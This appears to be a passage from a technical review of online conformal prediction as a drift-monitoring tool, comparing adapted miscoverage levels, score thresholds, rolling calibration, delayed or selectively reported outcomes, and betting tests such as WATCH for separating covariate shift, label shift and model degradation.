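The controller also weakens as the record grows longer. When Angelopoulos and colleagues forecast Google's share price with a deliberately small learning rate, the integrator steadied coverage for most of the series, but coverage swung more towards the end. They attribute this partly to summing errors over all time, because overall coverage can be close to its target while recent coverage is not. They propose summing errors over a trailing window instead, which would also stop old errors from offsetting new ones in an alarm.

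Controllers need separate limits even when they run on the same scores. Liu and colleagues ran 343 settings of the controller on one simulated series. All had coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%, but their average interval widths differed. Their own method averages the thresholds and penalises misses with a multiplier. The multiplier rises when the combined interval misses an outcome and falls when it covers one, but never below zero. Up to a constant factor, it is a CUSUM of coverage errors without an allowance, so chance runs of misses can also raise it.

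### The scorecaster

The scorecaster can adjust the threshold for a drift before any miss occurs, which keeps the drift out of the record of misses. Subtracting its forecast ŝ_t from both the score and the threshold leaves an ordinary error integrator, so the feedback corrects only the forecast's errors.

Suppose the residual scale grows evenly from 1 to 1.5 over 2,000 steps. Quantile tracking with η = 0.024 follows the rise but produces 34 more misses than the 10% target implies, for a miss rate of about 11.7%. If a scorecaster has learned the trend, its forecast ŝ_t raises the threshold and the miss rate stays at 10%. E_t and the correction q_t − ŝ_t then barely move, so the drift is visible only in ŝ_t and the total threshold q_t.

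Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar effect in four-week-ahead forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's 80% prediction sets missed 8 times in 10 weeks, when the target allows 2 misses. Their controller missed 3 times. Its scorecaster used recent errors, cases and deaths from all 50 states, so it could learn from errors in other states. An alarm based on excess misses would have counted six under the ensemble and one under the controller, although the ensemble's forecasts were equally poor in both cases.

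This separation is useful when the predictable part is harmless. In the paper's electricity example, a Transformer model forecast a whole day's demand at once, and the scorecaster learned how the forecast errors varied over the day. An alarm on q_t − ŝ_t would ignore that daily cycle and respond to departures from it. An operator who wants to detect slow deterioration also needs to chart ŝ_t, preferably comparing it with values from the same hour or season in earlier records.

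The coverage guarantee holds for any scorecaster whose forecasts stay within the bounds assumed for the scores, so good coverage does not show that the scorecaster forecasts well. If the scorecaster deteriorates, q_t − ŝ_t can shift even when the original model and the data stay the same. A scorecaster that fits noise makes the threshold more variable, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this happens when the scores contain no trend to predict.

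### Ranks and scores compared

The next table compares the level and the threshold after a lasting change in the residuals of the worked example. The level uses γ = 0.005 and the threshold uses a constant η = 0.024, so that without drift both return to their targets at almost the same speed. The table gives displacements in standard deviations, which are 0.015 for the level and 0.072 for the threshold.

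| Residual scale multiplied by | Required level | Displacement of the level | Required threshold | Displacement of the threshold | Steps for the threshold to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0136 | 5.8 | 2.47 | 11 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 6.6 | 3.29 | 23 | 180 |
| 3 | below 0.000001 | 6.7 | 4.93 | 45 | 240 |
| 8 | practically 0 | 6.7 | 13.16 | 159 | 550 |

The level is nearly the same whether the scale doubles or grows eightfold, whereas the threshold keeps rising in proportion to the scale. The threshold's advantage appears only after the alarm. If the scale grows by half, the average path reaches a limit of three standard deviations after 66 steps on the level and 64 on the threshold. If the scale triples, it takes 20 steps on both.

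The threshold has greater resolution than the miscoverage level, but adjusting it corrects the miss rate more slowly. In the tail, a small fall in the level moves the cut-off a long way, while a miss moves the threshold by the same amount everywhere. After the scale grows by half, adjusting the level brings the miss rate down to about 12% in 195 steps, while adjusting the threshold takes about 440. A larger η speeds up the correction but makes the threshold noisier.

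In the electricity experiment, adaptive conformal inference produced prediction sets with infinite average width for both forecasting models, and at least a tenth of the sets for the Transformer were infinite. With conformal PID control, 95% of the Transformer's sets were no wider than 0.249, on a scale where demand runs from 0 to 1. An operator can plot the finite threshold to track how severe the drift is, whereas the adapted miscoverage level gives only the share of sets that are infinite.

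Neither scale registers a change that leaves the distribution of the scores the same. Liu and colleagues reused a simulation from Gibbs and Candès in which the mean of Gaussian data jumps. The score is the absolute value of the outcome. When the size of the mean grows from 0.075 to 1.5, the required threshold rises from about 1.65 to 2.78. When the mean then flips from 1.5 to −1.5, the outcomes shift by three standard deviations, but the distribution of the scores doesn't change. Separate thresholds for the upper and lower ends of the interval would move in opposite directions after this flip.

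### The level without a conformal predictor

The adapted level is meaningful on its own only if it is tied to a miss probability. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) point out in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* that the coverage guarantee of adaptive conformal inference does not need a conformal predictor. Its proof requires only that the prediction set be the whole space at the low extreme of the level and empty at the high extreme. The guarantee holds even if the sets at levels between 0 and 1 are random.

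In an extreme case, a predictor ignores the data and outputs the empty set with probability α_t and the whole space otherwise. It misses with probability α_t regardless of the data, so the required level is always α. The long-run coverage is correct, but the trajectory of α_t contains no information about drift.

Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström therefore argue that prediction sets should at least be nested, meaning that a higher level never gives a larger set. Many ordinary models can supply nested sets, such as the intervals of a linear regression, without a calibration set. The level is then the model's nominal miss rate, and a displacement may reflect an error the model had from the start.

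Their wine experiment shows how much this can change the trajectory. They trained random forests on white wines and predicted the quality of 1,599 red ones, with a target miss rate of 10%. With a constant level, a conformal version missed 21.0% of outcomes, while the forest's own quantile intervals missed 6.6%. When they adapted the level with a step size of about 0.011, the average miss rates were 10.3% and 9.25%, respectively. Under the update rule, these rates imply final levels of about 0.05 for the conformal version and 0.23 for the forest's own intervals. The same change from white to red wine lowered one level and raised the other, so an alarm that responds only to a falling level would have missed the change when used with the forest's own intervals.

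The residual test, which bets on the difference between misses and levels, would fail on such a forest even without drift, because the nominal level need not equal the true miss probability. The test also cannot use q_t directly, because q_t is in score units and is not a probability. An operator can supply a miss probability by storing scores from a stable period and calculating the share above q_t. The test can use this share in place of α_t, with the same allowance for a finite set of scores. In the worked example, the share settles at the required level of 0.0136.

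## Rolling calibration, retraining and late outcomes

The adapted level depends on how new scores compare with calibration scores, so its response to a change depends on which calibration scores the operator keeps. The worked example has so far used a fixed calibration set, so when the residual scale grows by half, the level settles at 0.0136. With a rolling calibration window of the R most recent scores, the same lasting change produces a temporary dip.

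### How a rolling window erases the signal

Suppose R = 250. After k steps, k of the 250 scores come from the new distribution. About 1.36% of old scores and 10% of new ones lie above the cut-off that covers 90% of new outcomes, so up to step R

α* = 0.0136 × (1 − k/R) + 0.1 × k/R.

The table follows the average path of the level for a small and a large step size. (The figures for the worked example in this section are original calculations.)

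| Steps since the change | New scores in the window | Required level | Level, γ = 0.005 | Miss rate | Level, γ = 0.05 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.014 | 0.100 | 27.3% | 0.100 | 27.3% |
| 28 | 11% | 0.023 | 0.080 | 21.5% | 0.023 | 10.0% |
| 125 | 50% | 0.057 | 0.058 | 10.1% | 0.052 | 9.3% |
| 250 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.070 | 7.0% | 0.093 | 9.3% |
| 400 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.086 | 8.6% | 0.100 | 10.0% |

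With the small step size, the level meets the rising α* about halfway through the refill and falls no lower than 0.058. It then lags behind α*, so the dip outlasts the refill by a few hundred steps. With the large step size, the level reaches its lowest point after 28 steps and is almost back at 0.1 when the window has refilled. That dip is deeper, but it is only 1.6 times the standard deviation of the level's fluctuations at γ = 0.05.

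The excess of misses is also temporary. At γ = 0.005 it peaks at about 8.5 misses, and the overly wide sets in the following steps offset it. The accumulated coverage error is back to zero by the time the level returns to 0.1.

The average path no longer falls to 0.055, the alarm limit from the fixed calibration set. A rolling window also dampens chance fluctuations, because a large score that causes a miss lowers the level but raises α* once it enters the window. In a linear approximation, the level's standard deviation falls from 0.015 to about 0.011, which allows a limit of 0.067. The average path drops below this limit after about 57 steps and rises above it again after about 230. A longer window prolongs the signal. With R = 1,250, the level falls to about 0.030 and stays below 0.055 from roughly step 70 to step 740.

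The residual test also loses its signal as the rolling calibration set refills, whereas with a fixed set its evidence keeps growing for as long as the change lasts. With R = 250 and γ = 0.005, a bettor who knew the best stake at every step would gain about 7.7 nats over the entire refill, only slightly more than the 6.9 needed to multiply the capital by 1,000. The simpler stake, set as if the miss rate were already back at its target, would yield at most about 3.7 nats on average.

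If a repair returns the residuals to their old scale when the window is full of large scores, α* jumps to 0.273 and then declines to 0.1 over the next 250 steps. A dip in α* followed much later by a bump therefore suggests a repaired fault, while a dip alone is compatible with a continuing fault.

### A separate reference for monitoring

Gibbs and Candès argued for rolling windows in the paper that introduced DtACI. They call a fixed reference distribution "clearly problematic" under drift. Once old scores no longer resemble current ones, the coverage probability can deviate sharply from its target, and α* can swing so widely that an online update has trouble following it. Their experiments often use the most recent scores. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) also describes updating the training and calibration sets as the preferred practice,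 although it analyses the simpler setting without such updates.

These objections concern the prediction sets that users receive. An operator can produce those sets from a rolling window and keep a fixed reference set only for monitoring. In a background copy that uses the fixed reference set, the adapted level still falls to 0.0136.

It takes less work to log the deployed cut-off and compute the share of reference scores above it. In the example, this share is about 0.014 at step 125, when the deployed level is 0.058. Without drift, the share has a standard deviation of about 0.026 because the quantiles of only 250 scores are noisy, so the background copy gives a less noisy alarm.

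Simulations in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, by Lama El Halabi and Adam Brandt, support logging the cut-off, but they also show that the interval width reflects a lasting mean shift only briefly. The simulations used a window of 250 signed residuals, so the intervals could move up or down as well as widen. When the residual scale grew, the intervals stayed wider until the scale fell again. When the mean shifted, the intervals widened briefly and then narrowed around the new location. To track a lasting mean shift, the operator would therefore also need to log how far the interval's centre lies from the forecast.

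### Refitting the score model

Refitting the model can remove the cause of the displacement. If the operator refits every month and calibrates each new model on fresh data, the required level returns to about 0.1 immediately, and the adapted level climbs back over the next few hundred steps at γ = 0.005. This happens even if the new model is much less accurate than the original, because its calibration scores are as large as its new errors. If the operator instead keeps the degraded model's calibration scores after a successful refit, the adapted level rises above its target, as it does after a repair.

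*Certified Adaptive Refresh* tested replacing a language model with a weaker one. The new model missed 8.9% of answers with fresh calibration, below the 10% target, and 15.4% with a threshold from the old model's scores. Fresh calibration protects users, but it also removes the excess misses that would have lowered an adapted level.

The paper's own alarm runs one betting process through all such changes and never resets it, so evidence of excess misses carries over from one refit to the next. Each new configuration gets a certified allowance for misses, and the certificates share a single error budget. Without a shared budget, 100 independent certificates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that is wrong. If successive models kept getting weaker but each stayed within its allowance, the alarm would not go off, even though the answer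 sets would keep growing.

Online learning gradually removes the drift signal. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* simulated a linear relation between four inputs and an outcome, with coefficients that moved steadily from (2, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2, 1) over 2,000 steps. With a threshold that favoured recent residuals, a model that weighted all past data equally kept coverage at 88.6%, but its intervals had an average width of 4.30. With a tracked threshold, a model that forgot old data, with an effective memory of about 111 observations, reached 89.2% coverage and a width of 3.30. The noise alone requires a width of 3.29, so the drift had almost no effect on this threshold.

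A frozen copy of the original model would still have shown the drift. With the coefficients from the start of the stream, the standard deviation of the forecast errors would have grown from 1 to 3.3, and a threshold set for 10% misses would have missed about 62% of outcomes by the end. The operator has to run this copy alongside the current model on every new input and store its scores.

Jun and Ohn's method keeps revising past residuals, so its calibration set no longer shows how large the errors were when the forecasts were issued. An operator who wants that history has to save each residual before the method revises it.

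### Late outcomes

A forecast for τ steps ahead gets its error indicator τ steps after it was made. El Halabi and Brandt use the update

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With τ = 5, the level at step 6 depends on the level at step 1 and on nothing in between, the level at step 7 depends on the level at step 2, and so on. The update consists of τ interleaved sequences. Each behaves like ordinary adaptive conformal inference but moves only once every τ steps. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* and *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also handle late outcomes with interleaved copies, and the latter notes that this requires a known upper limit on the delay.

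The split delays detection. In the worked example with a fixed calibration set, each sequence still needs 66 of its own updates to reach the limit of 0.055, which takes 660 steps at τ = 10.

Averaging the latest level of all τ sequences gives a faster alarm. Each outcome moves this average by γ(α − err_t)/τ, so it behaves much like an undelayed level with step size γ/τ. For γ = 0.005 and τ = 10, its standard deviation is 0.0047, a limit three standard deviations below its mean is 0.086, and the average path reaches that limit after about 175 steps. If the fault lies in the forecasts themselves, for example because an input sensor has failed, the first affected outcome arrives τ steps after the fault, which adds τ steps to the detection time.

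A larger γ would speed up the average again. But at γ = 0.05, each sequence fluctuates as much as an undelayed level with that step size, and about a quarter of the sets after the change would contain every possible outcome.

The coverage guarantee weakens in the same proportion. El Halabi and Brandt prove that after T steps the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

(1/(γT)) × [sum over the τ sequences of max{α_1, 1 − α_1}] + τ/T,

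where α_1 is the starting level of each sequence. With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 181τ/T. At τ = 10, the margin after 10,000 steps is 18 percentage points, compared with 1.8 without delay.

#### One shared threshold

Another option is to keep a single threshold and update it with each error as it arrives. Wang and Simeone (2026) compare their own method with this one in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*. For scores between 0 and B and delays of at most d steps, the margin is B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T. This bound also applies to the adapted level, because ranks lie between 0 and 1. With the values above, the bound is 2.1 percentage points after 10,000 steps.

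The shared level also uses every outcome, so it falls about as fast as an undelayed one once outcomes arrive. But it can overshoot, because outcomes for sets issued before the correction keep moving it. Near α* in the worked example, each step corrects about 1.8% of the displacement. At that rate, according to the standard theory of delayed linear feedback, the level starts to overshoot when the delay exceeds about 20 steps, and the swings no longer die out when it reaches about 87. A reader of the chart could mistake these swings for a series of faults.

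#### What the shift simulations found

El Halabi and Brandt simulated mean shifts of 0.5 to 4 standard deviations as well as changes in residual scale. Each change lasted 800 steps, with a baseline segment of the same length before and after it. They averaged the length of the first coverage dip over ten random seeds. They chose γ separately for each setting, using a rule that favoured narrow intervals with adequate coverage.

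Longer delays generally made the dips deeper but not always longer. Between τ = 5 and τ = 40, the dip shortened from 131 steps to 114 for a mean shift of 4, and from 165 to 143 for an eightfold scale change. The authors suggest that the larger step sizes chosen at the longest delays may explain this. For the smallest scale change, which matches the worked example, the dip lengthened with the delay, from 158 steps at τ = 5 to 216 at τ = 20 and 243 at τ = 40. Its reported duration at τ = 1 was a single step, probably because coverage briefly crossed the 89% mark that defines a dip, rather than fully recovering.

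The dip was shorter with a window of 100 residuals than with 250 in 24 of 28 mean-shift settings, but the longer window did better in 27 of 35 scale-change settings. For the scale changes, the rule chose a much smaller γ with the shorter window, which probably slowed the recovery.

These durations describe coverage, not the time to an alarm. The window held 250 residuals and each segment lasted 800 steps, so α* was back near 0.1 for roughly the last 550 steps of each shift. Anyone who checked the level during those steps would probably have seen nothing unusual.

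Delay matters most when the disturbance is short. For residuals that each carried over a fixed share of the previous one, the results depended mainly on the ratio of the delay to the time over which that dependence fades. Once the delay was about as long as that time, past errors no longer helped to predict the next one. An alarm on the miscoverage level would then mostly go off after the disturbance had passed.

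### Missing and selectively observed outcomes

Some outcomes never arrive. If the operator sees each outcome with the same probability p, whether or not the prediction set missed it, skipping the update for unseen outcomes doesn't change the level's target but makes detection take 1/p times as long. Intermittent online conformal prediction compensates by dividing the step size by p whenever an outcome is available. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) traces this correction to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians use for missing data. The correction restores the average speed but divides the level's standard deviation by √p, which increases it. At p = 0.3 and γ = 0.005, the standard deviation is 0.027, so a limit three standard deviations below the target is 0.018, only just above the level required in the worked example.

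An unweighted level is biased when some outcomes are more likely to be observed than others. In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) used radio signals to locate devices in three buildings. The model had the least training data for the first building and the most for the third, and the probabilities of receiving feedback were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. Each building supplied a third of the cases, but the first would supply 56% of the feedback and the third only 11%. If the sets missed 20%, 8% and 2% of cases in the three buildings, the true miss rate would be 10% but the observed rate would be 14%, so an unweighted level would fall without any drift.

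Weighting each update by the inverse of its building's observation probability removes this bias, and the miss rate in their experiment converged to the 10% target. The weights also give rare feedback a large effect on the adapted level. With γ = 0.005, one observed miss in the third building would lower the level by 0.045, as much as nine excess misses would without weights. Their coverage bound therefore gets looser as the smallest observation probability falls.

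#### When misses affect what gets reported

Weights based on the inputs cannot correct the bias if the miss itself affects whether anyone reports the outcome. Suppose operators see misses with probability p₁ and covered outcomes with probability p₀. The update brings the share of misses among observed outcomes to α, so the true miss rate settles at

αp₀ / [αp₀ + (1 − α)p₁].

If users are twice as likely to report a miss as a success, the true miss rate settles at 5.3%. With ideal calibration, the level settles at 0.053, below the alarm limit of 0.055, even though the data have not changed. If misses are half as likely to be reported as successes, both the miss rate and the level settle at 0.182 before any drift. If the residual scale then grows by half, the level on a fixed calibration set settles at 0.045 instead of the 0.0136 it would reach with equal reporting. A new complaints form that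 changes the reporting rates could therefore move the level as much as a fault in the model. To estimate the reporting rates p₁ and p₀, the operator has to check a random sample of outcomes that nobody reported.

Time limits can have the same effect. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) discards responses that arrive more than D rounds late. If difficult cases take longest to resolve, such a rule removes more misses than covered outcomes. Wang and Simeone consider a related problem, in which a clinic can follow only a limited number of patients at a time. Their method randomly chooses which cases to track and for how long, so it can weight the outcomes it receives by known probabilities. The capacity needed to match the convergence rate of unlimited tracking grows only with the logarithm of T/d, where T is the number of predictions and d is the longest delay.

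The alarm can also affect which outcomes are observed. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a robot that uses its calibrated uncertainty to detect changes in a human expert's behaviour and then asks the expert for more feedback. An operator who collects more labels whenever the level is low has the same dependence and must record the sampling probability at each step to weight the updates correctly. Choosing in advance to leave a question unlabelled does not harm the betting alarm in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, because the bet on that question is zero.

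## Telling covariate shift, label shift and model degradation apart

A lasting change in the adapted level shows that the scores of the true outcomes now differ from those in the calibration set. We can't identify the cause from the level alone, because different causes can produce the same trajectory.

### Why one trajectory cannot identify the cause

With a frozen model, a fixed calibration set and independent observations, the error indicator at step t is 1 if S_t, the nonconformity score of the true outcome, exceeds the cut-off for level α_t. The next level depends only on α_t and this indicator. Given the starting level and the calibration scores, S_1, S_2 and so on therefore determine the whole trajectory of α_t, and inputs, forecasts and outcomes affect it only through these scores. Because the scores are independent, their individual distributions determine the probability distribution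 of the trajectory.

If a covariate shift and a fault in the model lead to the same distribution of S_t at every step, the trajectory also has the same distribution in both cases, so no rule based on it can tell them apart. Any such rule outputs "covariate shift" with the same probability whichever is the cause. Its two error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

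The argument extends to a rolling calibration window, because the window contains only earlier values of S_t. It also covers a tracked score threshold, the misses of a frozen threshold and a conformal CUSUM on the same scores. Serial dependence can make two causes distinguishable, because they may give the scores the same distribution at each step but different patterns over time. Refitting can also make them distinguishable, because a new model depends on the inputs and outcomes, not only on the scores.

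#### Three causes with the same scores

Suppose three quarters of all cases belong to an easy group, with a miss rate of 5% at the old threshold, and one quarter to a hard group, with a miss rate of 25%. The overall rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%. (The figures for this example are original calculations.)

Suppose prediction sets miss the true label 5% of the time in one group and 25% of the time in another. If the first group's share of the data falls from 75% to 25%, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%. Provided that nothing changes within either group, this is a covariate shift if the groups are kinds of input, such as younger and older patients, and a label shift if they are classes, such as two diseases.

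If the weights instead stay at 75% and 25%, but a fault gives two thirds of the easy group's cases the hard group's score distribution, then a quarter of all cases keep the easy distribution and three quarters have the hard one. This is the same mixture as after the reversal, so the miss rate at the old threshold is again 20%, and the miss rates also match at every other threshold.

Suppose the scores are absolute values of Gaussian variables, with a standard deviation of 1 in the easy group and 1.70 in the hard group. A threshold of 1.96 then gives the miss rates above. After any of the three changes, the required level falls from 0.1 to 0.040, and with γ = 0.005 the average path reaches the alarm limit of 0.055 after about 155 steps. The level depends only on the ranks of the scores, so an order-preserving rescaling to between 0 and 1, as for class probabilities, does not change it.

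*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a similar pair of scenarios. In one, the relation between inputs and labels changes so that some cases become intrinsically uncertain. In the other, that relation stays the same but uncertain cases become more common.

#### Speed, shape, direction and size

A gradual change is no easier to attribute than a sudden one. When the hard group's share has risen to w, the score distribution is the same as if a fault had spread to (w − 0.25)/0.75 of the easy group. A spreading fault can therefore produce every trajectory that a growing share of hard cases can.

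A lasting rise in the required miscoverage level suggests easier cases or a better fit, because a fault that only makes scores larger cannot raise it. A fall could come from covariate shift, label shift or model degradation.

An operator who knows each group's score distribution can use the size of the displacement to help identify the cause. Even if every case came from the hard group, the required level would be 0.029. A level that settles well below that cannot result from a change in the mix of the two groups. It could still result from inputs that the calibration set lacked, which is also a covariate shift.

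In practice, operators will also consider when the adapted miscoverage level began to fall. A fall that begins within an hour of a software release suggests a fault, and one that builds up over the first weeks of winter suggests influenza. The trajectory shows only the timing, so the evidence about the cause comes from the release log and the season.

### Separate levels for classes and input groups

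The ambiguity in the example disappears if each group has its own level and calibration scores, and each level is updated only from its own group's cases. This also works for classes, even though the class is unknown at prediction time. The prediction set includes each class whose score is within that class's current cut-off, and the observed class later determines which level to update.

After the weights reverse, both groups' required levels stay at 0.1 because the scores within each group have not changed. After the fault, the easy group's required level falls to 0.013 while the hard group's stays at 0.1. The easy group's average path reaches 0.055 after 74 of its own updates, or about 98 steps of the whole stream. The single level took 155 steps because it mixed the damaged group with an undamaged one.

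More generally, the levels behave as follows.

| Change | Level per class | Level per input group | Level per class within each input group | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | stays | can move | stays | inputs within each class keep their distribution |
| Covariate shift | can move | stays | stays | the groups capture every input that affects the scores |
| Both mixes change together | can move | can move | stays | only the proportions of class and group combinations change |
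| Model degradation | can move | can move | can move | none |

"Stays" refers to the required level, and all rows assume a frozen model.

Label shift changes the levels of input groups because it changes the mix of outcomes within them. Suppose the groups in the example are diseases, and younger patients make up 80% of those with the easy disease and 40% of those with the hard one. If the miss rate depends only on the disease, swapping the two diseases' weights raises the miss rate among younger patients from 7.9% to 17% at the old common threshold, even though the model performs as well on each disease as before.

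The assumption about input groups is the hardest to check. If "older patients" used to mean people around 70 and now means people around 85, the level for that group can fall even though the model has not changed, which would look like degradation. Movement in every column therefore does not prove a fault in the model. Levels that do not change are still evidence against the changes that would have moved them.

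#### Mixed causes

In winter, a clinic may see both older patients and more influenza. The levels per class and per age group can then all move, as they can when the model degrades. Tracking a level for each combination of disease and age group would distinguish this change in patient mix from degradation. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides a conformal method for such groups, which can depend on inputs and outcomes together.

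These finer levels can also miss changes. If one disease becomes more common only among older patients, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and the model may now predict badly for that age group. But cases of the disease within the age group may score as they did before, so the level for that combination stays at its target and the change appears only in the coarser levels.

#### What rare groups cost

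A change takes longer to detect in a group with few cases. The easy group completes 74 updates in 98 steps, but a group that supplies 5% of the cases would need about 1,480 steps to complete as many.

Its calibration is also poor. With 999 calibration scores, such a group has about 50, and the true miss probability at its cut-off varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.042, compared with 0.0095 for the full set. For the group, an alarm limit of 0.055 is therefore only about one standard deviation below the target. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes that a class with fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration cases, or nine for α = 0.1, gets an infinite threshold. Crossing ten classes with five age groups would leave an average of 20 scores per combination.

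A common remedy is to pool classes with similar scores and give each pool one threshold. Changes in class proportions within a pool then have little effect, because its classes have nearly the same score distribution. But a fault in one rare class affects only a small part of the pool's record.

Splitting the cases into non-overlapping groups does not by itself cause more false alarms. Each group's level changes only on that group's cases, so with ideal calibration and a limit of 0.055, the average run length for all the groups together stays near 27,000 steps. Running one set of levels for classes and another for input groups roughly halves that run length.

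Separate levels can also detect failures that don't change the single level. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* that a method can miss every case in a minority group and still meet its overall target if that group makes up a share α of all cases.

#### Groups that overlap

Input groups can overlap. For example, a patient can be both male and over 50. In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) handle this by giving each group a parameter and setting the score threshold to the sum of the parameters of the input's groups. With online gradient descent, each outcome changes those parameters by η(err_t − α), so a parameter that starts at 0 always equals η times the excess misses in its group.

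The parameter for each group shows the group's accumulated coverage error, but not the cause of that error. For example, a fault that affects patients over 50 also adds misses to the record for men, since some men are over 50, so the parameter for men moves too.

Bharti and colleagues remove the learning rate by running one betting game per group. Each parameter is a betting fraction times the capital in that game. It is no longer a count of misses, so an operator has to log the group errors separately. Their coverage bound for each group depends on how many cases the group has. With two groups, scores between 0 and 1, a 10% target and 10,000 steps, the margin is 2.6 percentage points for a group with 5,000 cases and 10.3 points for one with 500.

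### Martingales for changes within classes

Betting tests on the scores allow a similar separation. An ordinary conformal martingale responds to any loss of exchangeability, harmful or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also show in label-shift simulations that it can miss harmful changes. If the shift is present from the first observation, the data are exchangeable and the martingale's capital does not grow. With a short record from before the shift, the martingale detected a change that cut accuracy by more than 10% in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

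In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) splits the evidence of a change into one part for label shift and one for "concept shift", by which he means a change in the inputs of a given class, such as a new strain of influenza with different symptoms. A covariate shift usually changes these inputs too, so his method separates label shift from most other changes, but not covariate shift from model degradation.

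The test for concept shift ranks each new score only among cases with the same label. The test for label shift gives all cases of a class the same score, such as the class average, so once these scores are set, its result depends only on the order in which the labels arrive. If the data are exchangeable and the two tests break ties independently, their p-values are independent of each other. The product of the two tests' capitals is then also a test martingale, and its logarithm is the sum of the evidence for the two kinds of shift.

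Vovk applied the tests to 9,298 scanned handwritten digits from a public data set known to violate exchangeability. He scored each image by comparing its distance to the nearest image of another digit with its distance to the nearest image of the same digit. An ordinary martingale grew from 1 to more than 10¹⁸. The test for concept shift reached about 10¹⁰ and started rising only in the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. The test for label shift ended higher than the ordinary martingale.

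These amounts do not measure how much each cause contributed to the drift. When Vovk used only the distance to the nearest image of the same digit, the same images gave more evidence for concept shift and less for label shift. He also chose the betting settings partly for their performance on this data set.

The method works for any feature with finitely many values, so an operator can replace the label with an input group and test for changes within groups. The labels need not be independent. In handwritten text, for example, "u" almost always follows "q", but the shapes of successive "u"s can still be exchangeable.

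*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses a related pair of scores: the distance from a new case to its nearest neighbour among all inputs, and the distance to its nearest neighbour with the same label. A theorem in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) supports using a separate score for each cause. For a pure covariate shift, the best score is the input's density after the change divided by its density before, which does not involve the outcome.

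### WATCH: correct for the inputs, then test what remains

The density ratio can also correct the calibration scores. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction to separate covariate shift from a change in the outcomes for given inputs. It calls the latter concept shift, a term Vovk uses for a change in the inputs for given outcomes. The method also works for regression, where there may be no classes to condition on.

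WATCH runs two betting tests side by side. One compares each new input with its nearest neighbours. It uses only the inputs, so late labels do not delay it. The other uses the scores and starts as an ordinary conformal martingale.

When the capital of the input test crosses a set limit, WATCH begins to correct for the new mix of inputs. A classifier learns to distinguish new inputs from old ones, and its output gives an estimate ŵ(x) of the density ratio. Each calibration score i then receives the weight

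w_i = ŵ(x_i) / [sum of ŵ over the calibration inputs and the new input].

The p-value of a new score is the total weight of the scores above it, with ties broken at random. Prediction intervals use the same weights. If the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and the density ratio is correct, new scores look like draws from the weighted calibration distribution, so the weighted test's capital should not grow.

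In the example with two input groups, the correct ratios after the covariate shift are 1/3 for easy cases and 3 for hard ones. With these weights, the calibration scores represent 25% easy and 75% hard cases, like the new data. After the fault, the inputs are the same as before, so all ratios stay at 1 and weighting does not explain the higher scores. Weighting therefore distinguishes the two changes, even though their trajectories were identical.

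Prinster and colleagues assign the cause from the combination of the two tests.

| Test on inputs | Weighted test on scores | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| detects a change | no alarm | covariate shift that the weights can correct |
| detects a change | alarm | covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| detects nothing | alarm | changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

The rule has no separate result for mixed causes. If the patients become older and a sensor fails at the same time, both tests detect a change and the rule diagnoses an extreme covariate shift. A label shift can lead to the same diagnosis, because it usually changes both the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes. If the input test is too weak to detect a covariate shift, the rule instead diagnoses a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

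#### The benign shift and the harmful ones

The benefit was clearest on data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which covers health-care use and spending in the US. Prinster and colleagues simulated a shift towards younger and better-educated patients after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. Such patients tend to have fewer and less variable health problems, so the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals rose above its 90% target, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. On average over 200 repetitions, the weighted method narrowed its intervals, kept coverage near 90% and raised no alarm.

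An adapted level would have risen after this shift, so an alarm with upper and lower limits could have fired, but it would not have shown that the shift was harmless.

In experiments with mildly corrupted images, the weighted test produced about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary one. The averages were 7.3 versus 25.4 for handwritten digits and 12.2 versus 34.3 for small photographs.

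The correction hardly slowed the detection of harmful changes. When the team altered the relation between inputs and outcomes in three tabular data sets, the weighted test took 116, 190 and 173 observations on average, and the ordinary martingale took 115, 192 and 170. Podkopaev and Ramdas's betting test, which uses only the misses, took between 475 and 813. All three tests allowed a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. The advantage over tests that use only the misses was much smaller when the methods had an average run length of 20,000. The weighted test then took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the faster of two alarms on the misses took 111, 154 and 193.

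The evidence for the diagnosis itself is weaker. On the medical data, the average curves of the two tests followed the expected pattern for a benign covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a changed relation between inputs and labels. But these curves average over 200 runs, so they don't show how often the tests would correctly diagnose a single run, which is all an operator has.

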